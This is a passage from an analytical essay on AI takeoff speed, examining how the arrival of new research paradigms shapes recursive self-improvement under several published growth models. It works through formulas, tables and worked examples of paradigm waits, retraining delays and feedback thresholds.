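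They say the model leaves out both a radical new paradigm discovered by superhuman AI and an early end to progress in the current one, so it understates the chances of very fast and very slow outcomes. But the model still includes new paradigms implicitly, because its ceiling on progress is an estimate for all possible software. The first 2 to 6 orders of magnitude would make AI training as efficient as human learning over a lifetime. The remaining 4 to 10 would come from improving on human learning, for example with better data and with learning algorithms that don't have the physical constraints of a brain. Refinements to today's language models seem unlikely to achieve all of that. If deep learning ran out after three orders of magnitude, software in the model would keep improving as if researchers had immediately found a successor.

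The estimate of r also depends on where new methods come from. Davidson and Houlden started from a value of 1.4 for image recognition and raised it to 4, because better software makes AI more capable as well as reducing the computing power needed to run it. They lowered it to 3 because computing power for experiments would not grow, then to 1.7 because some algorithms work only on larger hardware than anyone has used before. Researchers get a fresh set of easy discoveries at each new scale only while hardware keeps growing. Finally, they lowered it to 1.2 to allow for returns getting worse before full automation.

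### Loops outside software

New paradigms matter less if AI can also speed up its own progress by other routes. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model an economy with several research sectors. Ideas get harder to find in each sector, but progress in one makes research in the others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. They derive a condition for growth that keeps accelerating, which Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, restate for AI as a sum:

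software loop + loop through training computers and data + loop through research computers > 1

In the first loop, the software loop, better AI finds better algorithms. In the second, it earns money that pays for more training, and in the third, the money pays for more experiments and more AI researchers. Suppose the loops' strengths are 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The software loop would die out on its own, but the total is 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1, so progress accelerates. If the current paradigm neared exhaustion and the returns to software research halved, the strengths of the first and third loops would halve too. The total would fall to 0.7, and the acceleration would end.

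In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, full automation of software research and 5% automation of other sectors lead within six years to a singularity, the point at which the equations give infinite output. This requires that ideas never run out. The singularity still occurs despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough. A shortage of new paradigms, unlike a bottleneck, would lower the returns to research itself.

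Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the probability that each feedback loop would sustain acceleration by itself: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. This order makes sense if new ideas are the scarce input, because companies can build more factories of an existing type without a new paradigm but can't improve software for long without new ideas.

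### What a constant return takes for granted

If r is constant, each doubling of cumulative research yields the same number of software doublings. That is unlikely within a single paradigm, because improvements run out. Suppose the first doubling of research in every paradigm produces 2 doublings of software, and the next four produce 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4. That makes 6 doublings of software from 5 doublings of research. An economist who measured the average r over several such paradigms would get 1.2, even though r falls from 2 to 0.4 within each one.

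The average stays at 1.2 only if a new paradigm arrives each time the research total grows 32-fold (five doublings). Using a constant r therefore implies that paradigms arrive on this schedule, with less time between them as research speeds up.

| Time for cumulative research to double | A new paradigm must arrive every |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 5 years |
| 3 months | 15 months |
| 1 month | 5 months |
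| 1 week | 5 weeks |

This is incompatible with exogenous arrival. An effort-dependent rule can produce the right average if d = 32^p, where p is the effort exponent and d is the difficulty factor, for example p = 0.5 and d = 5.7. Even then, the smooth curve leaves out chance, because its paradigms arrive exactly on time, whereas random arrivals would often come late.

The argument also applies when r declines slowly, as in Davidson and Houlden's model. In their model, r falls in equal steps as progress approaches a distant ceiling. But r could instead fall steeply as improvements to deep learning run out, then jump back up when somebody finds a successor. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the decline they assume could be much too slow or much too fast.

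### Growth spurts

Cunningham and colleagues use the same basic law but don't assume that its exponents are constant. They measure algorithmic efficiency, A, by how little computing power it takes to train a system to a given level. In their basic model, progress accelerates by itself when:

(effect of A on new discoveries) + (effect of AI capability on new discoveries) × (effect of A on AI capability) > 1

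Each effect is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. If an elasticity changes, the condition can hold this year and fail next year. Cunningham and colleagues call the resulting temporary acceleration a growth spurt, and they think one is likely because AI will help with some parts of AI development more than others.

Suppose training needs two algorithms whose costs add up, and AI can improve only the second. Then 1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2, where A is overall efficiency and A1 and A2 are the efficiencies of the two algorithms. If A1 and A2 both start at 1, A is 0.5. A tenfold improvement in the second algorithm raises A to 0.91, and further work on it can never raise A above 1. A 1% improvement in the second algorithm raises A by 0.5% at first, but by only 0.09% after the tenfold improvement. A low ceiling on improvement has the same effect. If code uses half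 of a chip's capacity, better code can at most double its speed.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work whose results take few resources to check, such as making a trained model run faster, and less with designing new architectures, which take many resources to test. New paradigms probably resemble the second kind of work. A spurt of progress could therefore end because AI had used up the easy improvements to the current paradigm, and the spurt would resume only when somebody improved the neglected part. The equations allow for such a stall but don't predict its length.

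Cunningham and colleagues also estimated whether AI progress is already sustaining its own acceleration. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks, and assumed a return to research of 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both roughly tripled each year. A 1% rise in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index, so progress sustains its own acceleration if each extra point raises research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. That is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high. They also think the gain per point is rising, so AI could cross the threshold soon.

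The return of 1 comes from a period when efficiency and research inputs grew steadily together, and Cunningham and colleagues don't expect it to hold if AI research takes off. They also doubt that AI would improve equally at everything. It may become very good at raising benchmark scores and still be poor at major breakthroughs, such as a way for models to learn efficiently in new environments. But a system optimising for benchmarks could also stumble on such a breakthrough. They give no probability for either outcome.

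Two other recent models also separate a lasting acceleration from a temporary one. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a ratio between how strongly AI progress feeds back into AI research and how fast further progress gets harder. If the ratio is below 1, each improvement has a weaker effect on the next development cycle. Rising difficulty can push the ratio below 1 and end a period of acceleration, and a new paradigm could raise it again by making progress easier.

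*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes the share of AI research tasks that AI can do from how much research it does per computer on those tasks. In the standard model, enough copies of a weak researcher can replace a strong one, which implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led OpenAI's work on its first GPT language model. The paper rejects this as implausible. If AI can't find new paradigms, more efficient software allows more copies to run, but they won't find one until AI becomes capable of that task.

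### Research taste and slope changes

The *AI Futures Model* (2025) comes from the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the AI 2027 scenario. It has three stages. In the first, AI automates coding, at a date the model derives mainly from METR's data on the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. In the second, AI develops the research taste of the best human researchers, meaning their skill at choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. In the third, AI improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence.

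Whether research taste alone can sustain an acceleration depends on how much more the best researchers get out of each experiment than the median researcher does, how quickly AI's taste improves as effective compute grows, and how quickly ideas get harder to find. In the median case, each doubling of the speed-up in AI research takes 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of the simulations, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and in 17% it takes less than 70% as long.

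Suppose the first doubling takes three months. If each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, ten take about six and a half years. If each takes 30% less time than the last, ten take under ten months. The full model also includes growth in computing power, which shortens the slower case. With parameters chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, the model gives a 26% chance that AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at almost every cognitive task) within a year. His own estimate is 30%. For the same transition within three years, he raised the model's 43% to 60%, partly because the model leaves out automation of the hardware industry. A correction in January 2026 made the model's predicted takeoff slightly slower.

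The model has no term for new paradigms, but Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the modellers, asks whether the trend in task length should include them "as a % chance per year of changing the slope". If that chance stayed the same every year, new paradigms would arrive regardless of research effort. But he also expects paradigm shifts to start soon after automation greatly accelerates AI research, which implies that the chance rises with effort. The shifts he has in mind would let AI learn continuously while it works and learn from much less data. He isn't sure that AI needs either ability to automate its own research.

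The length of tasks that AI can complete has grown faster since 2024. Kokotajlo thinks this is probably because companies greatly increased reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful attempts. He expects growth to return towards its long-run average once reinforcement learning uses most of the computing power for training. If the trend is a plain exponential, his version of the model has AI automating coding in 2034, but with the recent doubling time of about four months it happens in 2030. The forecast therefore shifts by four years depending on whether the speed-up from one change of method lasts.

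### Lindy's law and the shelf

Some writers estimate arrival directly, without a growth model. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander argues against people who think that language models can't lead to human-level AI and conclude that it must be far away. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. If nothing has replaced the current paradigm after t years, the chance that nothing replaces it in the next x years is:

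t / (t + x)

The Transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the median wait for an equally important advance is nine more years, and there is a 25% chance of one within three. Alexander dates deep learning to 2010, which gives a median wait of sixteen years for an advance that large and a 25% chance of one within about five. He concludes that even someone who thinks a new paradigm is necessary should take seriously the chance that it arrives in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

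Under Lindy's law, the arrival rate after a wait of t years is 1/t, so it falls from 11% a year after nine years to 5.6% after eighteen. The next table compares Lindy's law to Poisson arrival with the same median.

| Time from now | Lindy's law: chance of a new paradigm | Constant rate: chance of a new paradigm |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 25% | 21% |
| 9 years | 50% | 50% |
| 27 years | 75% | 88% |
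| 81 years | 90% | 99.8% |

The falling rate doesn't have to mean that discovery gets harder. Even if the rate is constant, a long wait is a reason to lower one's estimate of it. Lindy's law uses only the length of the wait, so its forecast depends on which event the wait is measured from. Alexander's list of landmark discoveries also includes chain of thought, in which a model reasons step by step before it answers, and he dates it to 2024. Counting from then, the law would give a 25% chance of an equally large advance within eight months.

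Alexander treats the Lindy estimate as an upper bound on the wait for a new paradigm. Paradigms may get harder to find, but he thinks growing numbers of researchers usually cancel this out, and AI research has grown unusually fast even before AI systems contribute much to it. He also expects the next one to take effect sooner than the Transformer did. Five years passed between the Transformer's invention and ChatGPT, but companies spent most of that time scaling up, and they now have the computers.

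Alexander's last argument implies a different rule, in which a new paradigm arrives once the current one is exhausted and comes from existing ideas, as in Horii's model. Language models still improve when companies add computing power, so the companies have little reason to risk a new approach. If scaling stopped working, he expects a few months of confusion while laboratories tried out proposals "that they already have lying around". This argument also undermines the Lindy estimate, because if laboratories haven't been looking for a replacement, nine years without one is weak evidence of how long they would take to find one. Alexander gives no examples of such proposals, and they may not work at scale.

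### How much research a new paradigm would need

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, also thinks that language models won't scale to superintelligence, but he expects a much faster takeoff once their successor arrives. He thinks that getting from the first useful version of the new paradigm to superintelligence would take very little research, perhaps dozens or hundreds of person-years. A lab with 1,000 researchers would do 300 person-years of work in under four months. In the AI 2027 scenario, 330,000 AI researchers thinking at 57 times human speed do about 1.6 million person-years of work in a single month, and superintelligence takes more work than that.

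Byrnes suggests that an early version of the next paradigm may already exist in a form that barely works. For the sake of argument, he gives the example of the line of research behind AlphaZero, which produced excellent players of board games but has had almost no economic use. He expects language models to help researchers discover the new paradigm, as earlier research tools did, but not to discover it by themselves. His view is mostly about what happens after the paradigm arrives, and he gives no rate for its arrival.

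One of the AI 2027 forecasters replied that the scenario's person-years overstate the work done, because so many researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's efforts. If they were equivalent to only 100 researchers thinking at 50 times their speed, a month's work would come to about 250 years for a team of 100 people. The forecaster still thought that getting from useful AI to superintelligence would take at least thousands of person-years, and put a takeoff as fast as Byrnes's at roughly the 95th percentile. They also leaned towards expecting fairly large shifts in method before superintelligence, although their scenario has no rule for when such shifts arrive.

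A researcher who disagreed with Byrnes's general picture of takeoff put the chance of a sudden jump in AI progress at about 10% before AI can fully automate AI research, and about 20% at any point before AI becomes vastly superhuman. A jump here means a paradigm shift or other large algorithmic advance that suddenly yields at least two years' worth of overall AI progress, or perhaps a 400-fold rise in effective compute. The researcher thinks more computing power, more research and the automation of research all make a jump more plausible.

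These figures are low because they cover only jumps. The same researcher put only about 30% on reaching superintelligence basically by scaling language models, so a new paradigm is more likely than not. But new technologies usually work badly at first, and a paradigm that improves gradually from a poor start produces no jump.

The two probabilities imply yearly rates of sudden jumps before and after full automation. If no jump has happened before full automation, the chance of one afterwards is 0.10/0.90, or 11%. If full automation is four years away and AI becomes vastly superhuman a year later, the rate is 2.6% a year before automation and 12% a year after it, about 4.5 times as high. If research labour grows 900-fold at that point, as Davidson and Houlden assume, the effort exponent p is about 0.22. With a two-year takeoff instead, the rate roughly doubles and p is about 0.12.

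## How does the arrival rule change takeoff speed?

An effort exponent of 0.12 or 0.22 is hard to translate into a takeoff speed, so here is a worked example. Its round numbers are illustrative and don't come from any published model.

Suppose a paradigm holds six years of progress at today's pace. Once researchers have used it up, they take four years on average to find a successor, so a full cycle averages ten years. AI then takes over the research and makes work within a paradigm 8 times faster, so the six years of progress take nine months. The arrival rule determines what happens to the four-year wait.

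| | Refining | Average wait | Full cycle | Speed-up | Chance of a successor within a year of search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 6 years | 4 years | 10 years | | 22% |
| Constant arrival rate | 9 months | 4 years | 4.75 years | 2.1 times | 22% |
| Rate rises by the square root of 8 | 9 months | 1.4 years | 2.2 years | 4.6 times | 51% |
| Rate rises 8-fold | 9 months | 6 months | 1.25 years | 8 times | 86% |
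| Successors already on the shelf | 9 months | 3 months | 1 year | 6.3 times | |

Under a constant rate, even infinitely fast refinement would leave a four-year wait in every cycle, so the speed-up cannot exceed 10/4, or 2.5. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, the principle that the part of a job that can't be sped up limits the gain from speeding up the rest. The limit would be 7 if successors took one year to find instead of four, and 1.6 if they took ten.

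If laboratories already have successor paradigms available and need three months to adopt one, AI cuts the cycle from 6.25 years to 1. This is the shortest cycle in the table, but the speed-up is less than eightfold because AI doesn't shorten the three months. The speed-up lasts only until the available successors run out.

The speed-up of 8 is the median in Davidson and Houlden's simulation for Forethought, for a 900-fold rise in research labour. They cite a survey from another paper, in which five AI researchers' answers imply a speed-up of 10 or 28, depending on how the question was asked. Davidson and Houlden's own calculation with the law of idea production gave 15, but they chose a lower median to be conservative, partly because earlier AI systems will already have made some of the easy improvements.

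In their formula, 30 times as many researchers raise the pace 2.8-fold, while researchers who think 30 times as fast raise it 5.5-fold, because faster thinking doesn't add duplicated work. If that also holds for new paradigms, faster thinking would shorten the wait more than adding researchers would. If a 900-fold rise in labour raises the arrival rate 8-fold, the effort exponent p is about 0.3, and if it raises the rate by the square root of 8 (about 2.8-fold), p is about 0.15.

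### The first nine months

The arrival rules make no difference until the current paradigm runs out. In the example, that happens nine months after AI takes over if the paradigm is fresh at that point, or four and a half months after if half its room is already gone.

Much of a takeoff can happen in that time. Davidson and Houlden estimate that effective compute has grown about tenfold a year and that half of the growth comes from software. At that rate, software gets about 3.2 times better each year and 1,000 times better in six years, so a paradigm in the example amounts to a thousandfold improvement.

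Chan and colleagues calculate that if returns to research stayed at the levels Ho and Whitfill estimated, AI progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half of full automation. With the averages for λ and β, the pace is proportional to the software level raised to the power 0.39, so a tenfold rise requires software to improve about 370-fold. That improvement would fit within a new paradigm but use up about 85% of its room, measured in doublings. If the current paradigm were already more than 15% used up at full automation, the forecast would depend on a new one arriving in time.

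### If the search never stops

The example assumes that nobody looks for a successor until the current paradigm runs out. This is a mild form of exhaustion-dependent arrival, because faster refinement exhausts the paradigm sooner and so starts the search sooner. AI laboratories may work differently, since some of their researchers are presumably always looking for new approaches.

Suppose instead that the search for a successor runs continuously, and that everyone switches as soon as someone finds one, even if the old paradigm isn't exhausted. Before AI, researchers then have something left to refine 78% of the time. If AI exhausts each paradigm in nine months and the arrival rate doesn't change, that share falls to 17%. Researchers work 8 times as fast when they have something to refine, but they have it much less often, so overall progress is only about 1.8 times as fast. If the arrival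 rate also rises 8-fold, the share stays at 78% and progress is 8 times as fast.

Under a constant arrival rate, the speed-up is slightly smaller if the search never stops (1.8 instead of 2.1), because faster refinement no longer makes the search start earlier. The limit also falls, from 2.5 to 1.9. If researchers finish the old paradigm before they move, the speed-up is 1.7. The gap between a constant rate and one that rises with effort is about as wide in all these versions, so the result doesn't depend much on when the search begins.

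### How much is left to luck

Averages don't show the spread of outcomes, which may matter as much to anyone planning for takeoff. The next table gives the range that covers the middle 80% of cases, with the random wait that Poisson arrival implies.

| | Average cycle | Middle 80% of cases | Longest relative to shortest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 years | 6.4 to 15.2 years | 2.4 times |
| Constant arrival rate | 4.75 years | 1.2 to 10 years | 8.5 times |
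| Rate rises by the square root of 8 | 2.2 years | 0.9 to 4.0 years | 4.4 times |
| Rate rises 8-fold | 1.25 years | 0.8 to 1.9 years | 2.4 times |

If AI speeds up only refinement, the predictable part of the cycle, most of the cycle is spent waiting for a new paradigm. That wait is unpredictable, so the outcome depends mostly on luck. If new paradigms arrive at a constant rate, there is a 10% chance that the first cycle with AI takes longer than ten years, the average cycle length without AI. There is also a 22% chance that a successor turns up within a year of search, which would make it look for a while as if research effort had a large effect.

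If research effort speeds up the arrival of paradigms as much as it speeds up their refinement, the whole distribution of times shrinks by the same factor, and takeoff is no less predictable than earlier progress. If successor paradigms have already been found and are waiting to be used, chance plays almost no role until they run out.

A forecaster who doesn't know the rule faces a wider spread of arrival times than any single rule implies. Someone who thinks a constant rate and an 8-fold rise are equally likely should put the chance of a successor within one year of search at 54%, close to the 51% under the square-root rule. But they should put the chance of still having no successor after five years at 14%, compared with only 3% under the square-root rule. Using the square-root rule as a compromise between the two values of p therefore greatly understates the chance of a long stall.

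*The Post Science Paradigm of Scientific Discovery* (2025) applies the growth formula of Aghion and Howitt to science:

growth = ln q × μ − δ

Here μ is the rate at which AI-enabled discoveries displace a paradigm, q is the gain in quality from each one, and δ is a deduction that an open scientific culture is supposed to keep low. The paper then extends the model from a constant Poisson rate to a wider class of arrival distributions and claims that AI's transformative effect holds across them. That is plausible for long-run average growth, which depends on the average gap between discoveries and not on how the gaps vary. But the argument depends on AI raising μ, and the arrival rules differ on whether it does.

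The distribution of waiting times also matters a good deal over the few paradigms that a takeoff would involve. If finding a successor takes four sequential steps averaging one year each, the average wait is still four years, but under the constant rule the middle 80% of cycles last 2.5 to 7.4 years instead of 1.2 to 10.

### When AI researchers multiply

This section has so far treated AI as a one-time boost to research. In a real takeoff, better software would let the same computers run more AI researchers, who would find the next paradigm sooner and so improve the software again. Whether the time between paradigms then shrinks towards zero depends on how quickly new paradigms get harder to find.

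Davidson and Houlden use an effort exponent of λ × α, or 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, for software progress, with computing power for experiments held fixed. Suppose the same exponent applies to paradigms, and each paradigm makes software 1,000 times better, allowing 1,000 times as much AI labour. The extra labour then multiplies the arrival rate by 1,000^0.3, or 7.9. The next paradigm is also harder to find by a difficulty factor d, so each expected wait is d/7.9 times the previous one. Starting from six months, the expected waits are as follows.

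| Difficulty factor d | First wait | Second | Third | Fourth | Sum of all waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 months | 1.5 months | 12 days | 3 days | 8 months |
| 4 | 6 months | 3 months | 1.5 months | 3 weeks | 12 months |
| 7.9 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | No limit |
| 16 | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years | 4 years | No limit |

The waits between paradigms shrink, and their sum stays finite, only if d, the factor by which each paradigm is harder to find than the one before, is less than 7.9. If d is 4, all the waits add up to about twice the first one. If d is 16, the waits double each time, and progress slows down even though the number of AI researchers has grown a thousandfold. Chance affects the actual dates, but not whether the total wait is finite.

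The threshold is 1,000^p, so it rises from 2.8 if p is 0.15 to 32 if p is 0.5. It also depends on what counts as more labour. Davidson and Houlden estimate that doubling training efficiency is worth about two doublings in the number of AI researchers, because developers can use the gain to train a smarter model. By that estimate, a thousandfold gain in efficiency raises the arrival rate 63-fold instead of 7.9-fold.

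The historical pace of new paradigms is weak evidence about d. If paradigms arrived at a steady pace, rising difficulty must have offset the growth in research inputs. Suppose research labour and computing power both grew tenfold between one paradigm and the next. With λ at 0.6, that growth alone would have made paradigms arrive 4 times as fast, so d would have to be about 4 to keep the pace steady. With d at that value, the waits between paradigms would shrink after automation.

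For AI the result is different, because computing power has grown much faster than that. Davidson and Houlden's figures imply growth of a little over threefold a year, or about 100,000-fold in ten years. If labour grew tenfold in the same time, research input as they define it grew 1,000-fold, and d would have to be about 63 for new paradigms to arrive at a steady pace. If computing power were fixed and labour counted only the number of AI copies, each wait would be 8 times longer than the last. If labour also counted how smart the models are, the rise in the rate and the rise in difficulty would cancel almost exactly.

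These calculations use borrowed exponents, and there have been too few AI paradigms to show that they arrived at a steady pace. But the calculations point to a specific disagreement about AI researchers working on a fixed stock of computers. Someone who thinks growing computing power drove past discoveries should expect these researchers to stall, while someone who thinks people drove those discoveries should expect shorter waits between new ones. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on whether computing power is a bottleneck mixed, because nobody knows whether experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs.

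### Building, retraining and scaling

A newly discovered paradigm needs more work before anyone can use it. In AI, the equivalents of the components in Helpman and Trajtenberg's model are probably specialised code, suitable training data and chips that run the new method well. Developers also have to scale up the method, as they did with the Transformer, and train a new system on it.

Chan and colleagues consider training runs the most significant step that simply takes time, since a run can now last three months or more. They say developers can get around this by continuing to improve one model after its main training, or by using more efficient methods to reach a given level with less training. They say there is no direct evidence on how much of a bottleneck training time would be, or how far these methods can go.

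Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025), a rough research note by Tom Davidson, examines how retraining would affect a takeoff driven by software. In the basic case, software has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. For the whole cycle to run twice as fast, training must also take half as long. Developers can achieve this by using one doubling of efficiency to shorten the training run instead of making the model smarter. Software then has to double six times instead of five, so the acceleration takes about 20% longer. The proportional delay is largest in the most explosive cases, since a takeoff that would have needed one doubling now needs two.

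The note also contains a simple simulation in which retraining slows takeoff much more. It starts when an AI trained for 100 days has just automated AI research, and compares how long the equations take to reach infinite capability with and without retraining.

| Doublings of software needed to double the pace | Without retraining | With retraining, first run 100 days | With retraining, first run 30 days |
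|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

The two results differ because the 20% figure is based on developers gradually shortening their training runs as progress speeds up, whereas in the simulation AI automates research suddenly, while training runs are still long. Davidson concludes that a software explosion would probably not finish within ten months unless training runs were already much shorter or improvements that need no retraining turned out to be large.

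Forethought later added retraining to the larger simulation by Davidson and Houlden. The chance of fitting three years of AI progress into one year was 57% with retraining and 56% without. With the median values, software has to double 20 times before the pace of progress doubles, so one extra doubling makes little difference. Retraining also softens the later slowdown, because training runs can lengthen again as progress slows.

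All of this concerns better versions of a known kind of system. A new paradigm is probably harder to speed up, because further work on an existing model doesn't turn it into one built on a different principle. Developers would have to train the new system from scratch, most likely at a small scale first and then at larger ones, starting each run only after seeing the results of the last. Three runs of three months each would take nine months.

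Suppose that building, retraining and scaling add six months to every cycle in the worked example, both before and after automation. The speed-up falls only from 2.1 to 2.0 under a constant rate, but from 4.6 to 3.9 under the square-root rule, from 8 to 6 under the 8-fold rule, and from 6.3 to 4.5 with successors on the shelf. Delays therefore reduce the speed-up most in the fastest scenarios, which narrows the difference between the rules. They also make the timing slightly more predictable, because they lengthen every cycle by the same amount.

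The effect is larger when AI labour grows with software. The next table shows the case in which each paradigm is 4 times harder to find than the one before and refinement also speeds up 7.9-fold per paradigm.

| Cycle | Without delays | With a six-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| First | 15 months | 21 months |
| Second | 4.2 months | 10.2 months |
| Third | 1.7 months | 7.7 months |
| Fourth | 0.8 months | 6.8 months |
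| Fifth | 0.4 months | 6.4 months |
| All five | 22 months | 52 months |

Without delays, the five cycles take under two years, almost all of it spent on the first two. With delays, they take more than four years, and the cycle length settles at a little over six months.

### Why growth can't reach infinity on a fixed schedule

Many takeoff models have growth so fast that software becomes infinite on a particular date. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that this result depends on treating progress as continuous. The standard equation is:

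rate of change of A = k × A^s

Here A is AI capability or efficiency and k is a constant. When AI does all the research, s equals 1 + λ − β in the law of idea production. If s is 1, growth is exponential, and if s is above 1, A reaches infinity at a finite date. Modellers mean that the curve fits for a while and that something else takes over before that date, not that A will actually become infinite.

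In equations of this form, any growth faster than exponential becomes infinite in a finite time. Ord's first point is that this need not hold for other equations. If A grows at a rate of A × log A, it grows faster than any exponential but never becomes infinite. This could happen if A is the number of AI researchers and each becomes slightly more productive as their number grows, because they learn from one another.

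Ord's main argument is that an improvement to AI does not improve AI research until developers have built, tested and deployed the improved system. He calls the time for one trip round this feedback loop the generation time. If it is always three months, AI makes only four trips a year. Each trip adds a finite amount, however large, so A is still finite at the end of any year.

For A to reach infinity at a finite date, two things must both be true:

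- The generation times must shrink fast enough that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total.
- A must grow without limit as the number of trips grows.

Generation times can shrink towards zero and still add up to an infinite total, as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on do, whereas 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 2. Ord's example of the second pattern comes from a 1985 paper by Ray Solomonoff, an early AI theorist. If AI researchers run on the computers they improve, and the first doubling of computing speed takes two years, the next takes one year and the one after that six months, so speed becomes infinite after four years.

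The size of each improvement matters little. If the nth trip has a generation time of 1/n, A stays finite at every date, even if every trip multiplies it by 2^A. If generation times shrink slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, A becomes infinite in finite time, even if the nth trip adds only 1/n.

The waits for new paradigms in the example are generation times in this sense, and the condition on d is a case of Ord's first condition. If each paradigm is 4 times harder to find than the one before and there are no delays, infinitely many cycles would fit into about 22.4 months. A fixed delay of even one day per paradigm would rule that out. Under a constant arrival rate, infinitely many cycles cannot fit into a finite time, because the average wait never falls below four years.

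Ord thinks a minimum generation time is very likely. Some loops are short, and an AI system may take only seconds to rewrite the software tools around it. But these short loops cover only a small part of what makes AI better at research, so they would soon run out of improvements if nothing else changed. Improving pretraining, the long first stage of training, takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology could take decades.

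If the generation time has a floor, he expects growth to be exponential while people do the research, then faster than exponential as AI takes over and the generation time falls. Once the generation time reaches the floor, he expects exponential growth again, but much steeper, until it levels off near some limit. In the worked example with six-month cycles, software would improve a millionfold a year in the steep stage, which is twelve times today's pace on a logarithmic scale.

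That stage would not last long. Davidson and Houlden put the ceiling on software 6 to 16 factors of ten away, and each paradigm in the example covers three, so about two to five paradigms would reach it. Over so few paradigms, it hardly matters whether the series is infinite or just long, and most of the timing depends on the first two or three waits for a new paradigm.

Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish an "intelligence explosion", in which capability becomes infinite in finite time, from "self-sustaining acceleration", in which growth speeds up by itself. Ord adds that one can't tell which is under way by measuring growth for a while. Capability that grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third would never become infinite if that pattern continued. He suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main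 stages of training.

Ord stresses that none of this makes a takeoff safe. Even if AI only made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, a decade of progress would happen every year. In the worked example, only a constant arrival rate keeps the overall speed-up far below tenfold.

### A reproduction number for AI research

The ratio in Mikhail Burtsev's *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* works like the reproduction number of an epidemic, the number of new infections that each infection causes:

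R = (χ × a) / σ

Here a measures how strongly better AI raises the productivity of AI research, χ is the share of that gain that remains after testing, integration and deployment, and σ measures how fast further progress gets harder. Small improvements build on one another only while R is above 1.

In the law of idea production, with AI doing all the work on a fixed stock of computers, a is λ, χ is 1 and σ is β, so R equals λ/β, the returns parameter r discussed earlier. Cunningham and colleagues' threshold, a total feedback above 1, is the same condition when there is no delay. Burtsev adds a delay, τ, between an improvement and its effect on research.

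In his basic model, more research effort speeds up progress but leaves R unchanged, so rapid progress is not evidence that AI is accelerating itself. However much effort goes in, a small gain can't grow faster than ln R/τ. If τ is half a year, the gain takes at least six months to double when R is 2, and almost two years when R is 1.2. This agrees with Ord, because a fixed delay still allows growth faster than exponential but rules out reaching infinity at a finite date.

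Burtsev treats a paradigm as a stretch of capability x that ends at a limit X. Progress gets harder as x approaches the limit, with σ = β/(X − x), where β now describes how steeply the paradigm runs out. R therefore falls towards zero near the end of any paradigm, however strong the feedback. In one of his scenarios, a is 6, β is 2 and X is 1. R falls below 1 when x reaches about 0.67, and is down to 0.6 when x reaches 0.8. If a breakthrough then moved the limit to 1.5, R would jump to 2.1 and progress would accelerate again. Burtsev expects several separate periods of acceleration as successive paradigms open up and run out.

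His numerical scenarios stay within one paradigm. He places human-level AI at x = 0.5 and superintelligence at x = 0.8. Human-level AI arrives in 24 years if AI doesn't help with research. The time between the two thresholds depends heavily on a.

| Strength of feedback (a) | Years to human-level AI | Years from there to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
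| 6 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Burtsev chose these values to illustrate different kinds of behaviour, not as forecasts. The results also depend on where he puts the thresholds. Both lie below the limit of the paradigm, so reaching them never requires a new one. If superintelligence were at 1.2 instead of 0.8, no feedback within the first paradigm could reach it, even with a = 15. The model has no rule for when the limit moves, so the date of superintelligence would then depend on which arrival rule was added. With the figures from the worked example, the expected wait for the breakthrough would be four years under a constant rate and six months if the rate had risen 8-fold.

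## Would automated researchers find paradigms faster?

In the worked example, automated researchers cut the wait for the next paradigm from four years to six months only if they raise the arrival rate as much as they speed up refinement. Most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 concerns refinement, where AI systems have improved quickly. Whether they would also find new approaches sooner depends on what limits discovery, which could be the number of researchers, time to think, or computers to test ideas on.

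### More copies or faster thinking

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, argues that extra copies of an AI researcher would hardly help. Liang treats a project as a long series of decisions. A fraction ν of them are novel, which means that nothing the AI has learned tells it what to choose, and somebody has to think them through one after another. Any number of agents can share the rest. With N agents, the project speeds up by this factor:

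speed-up = 1 / (ν + (1 − ν)/N)

If a tenth of the decisions are novel, ten agents make the project 5.3 times as fast and a thousand make it 9.9 times as fast, but the speedup can never exceed 10 times. This is Amdahl's law again, with novel decisions in place of the wait for a paradigm.

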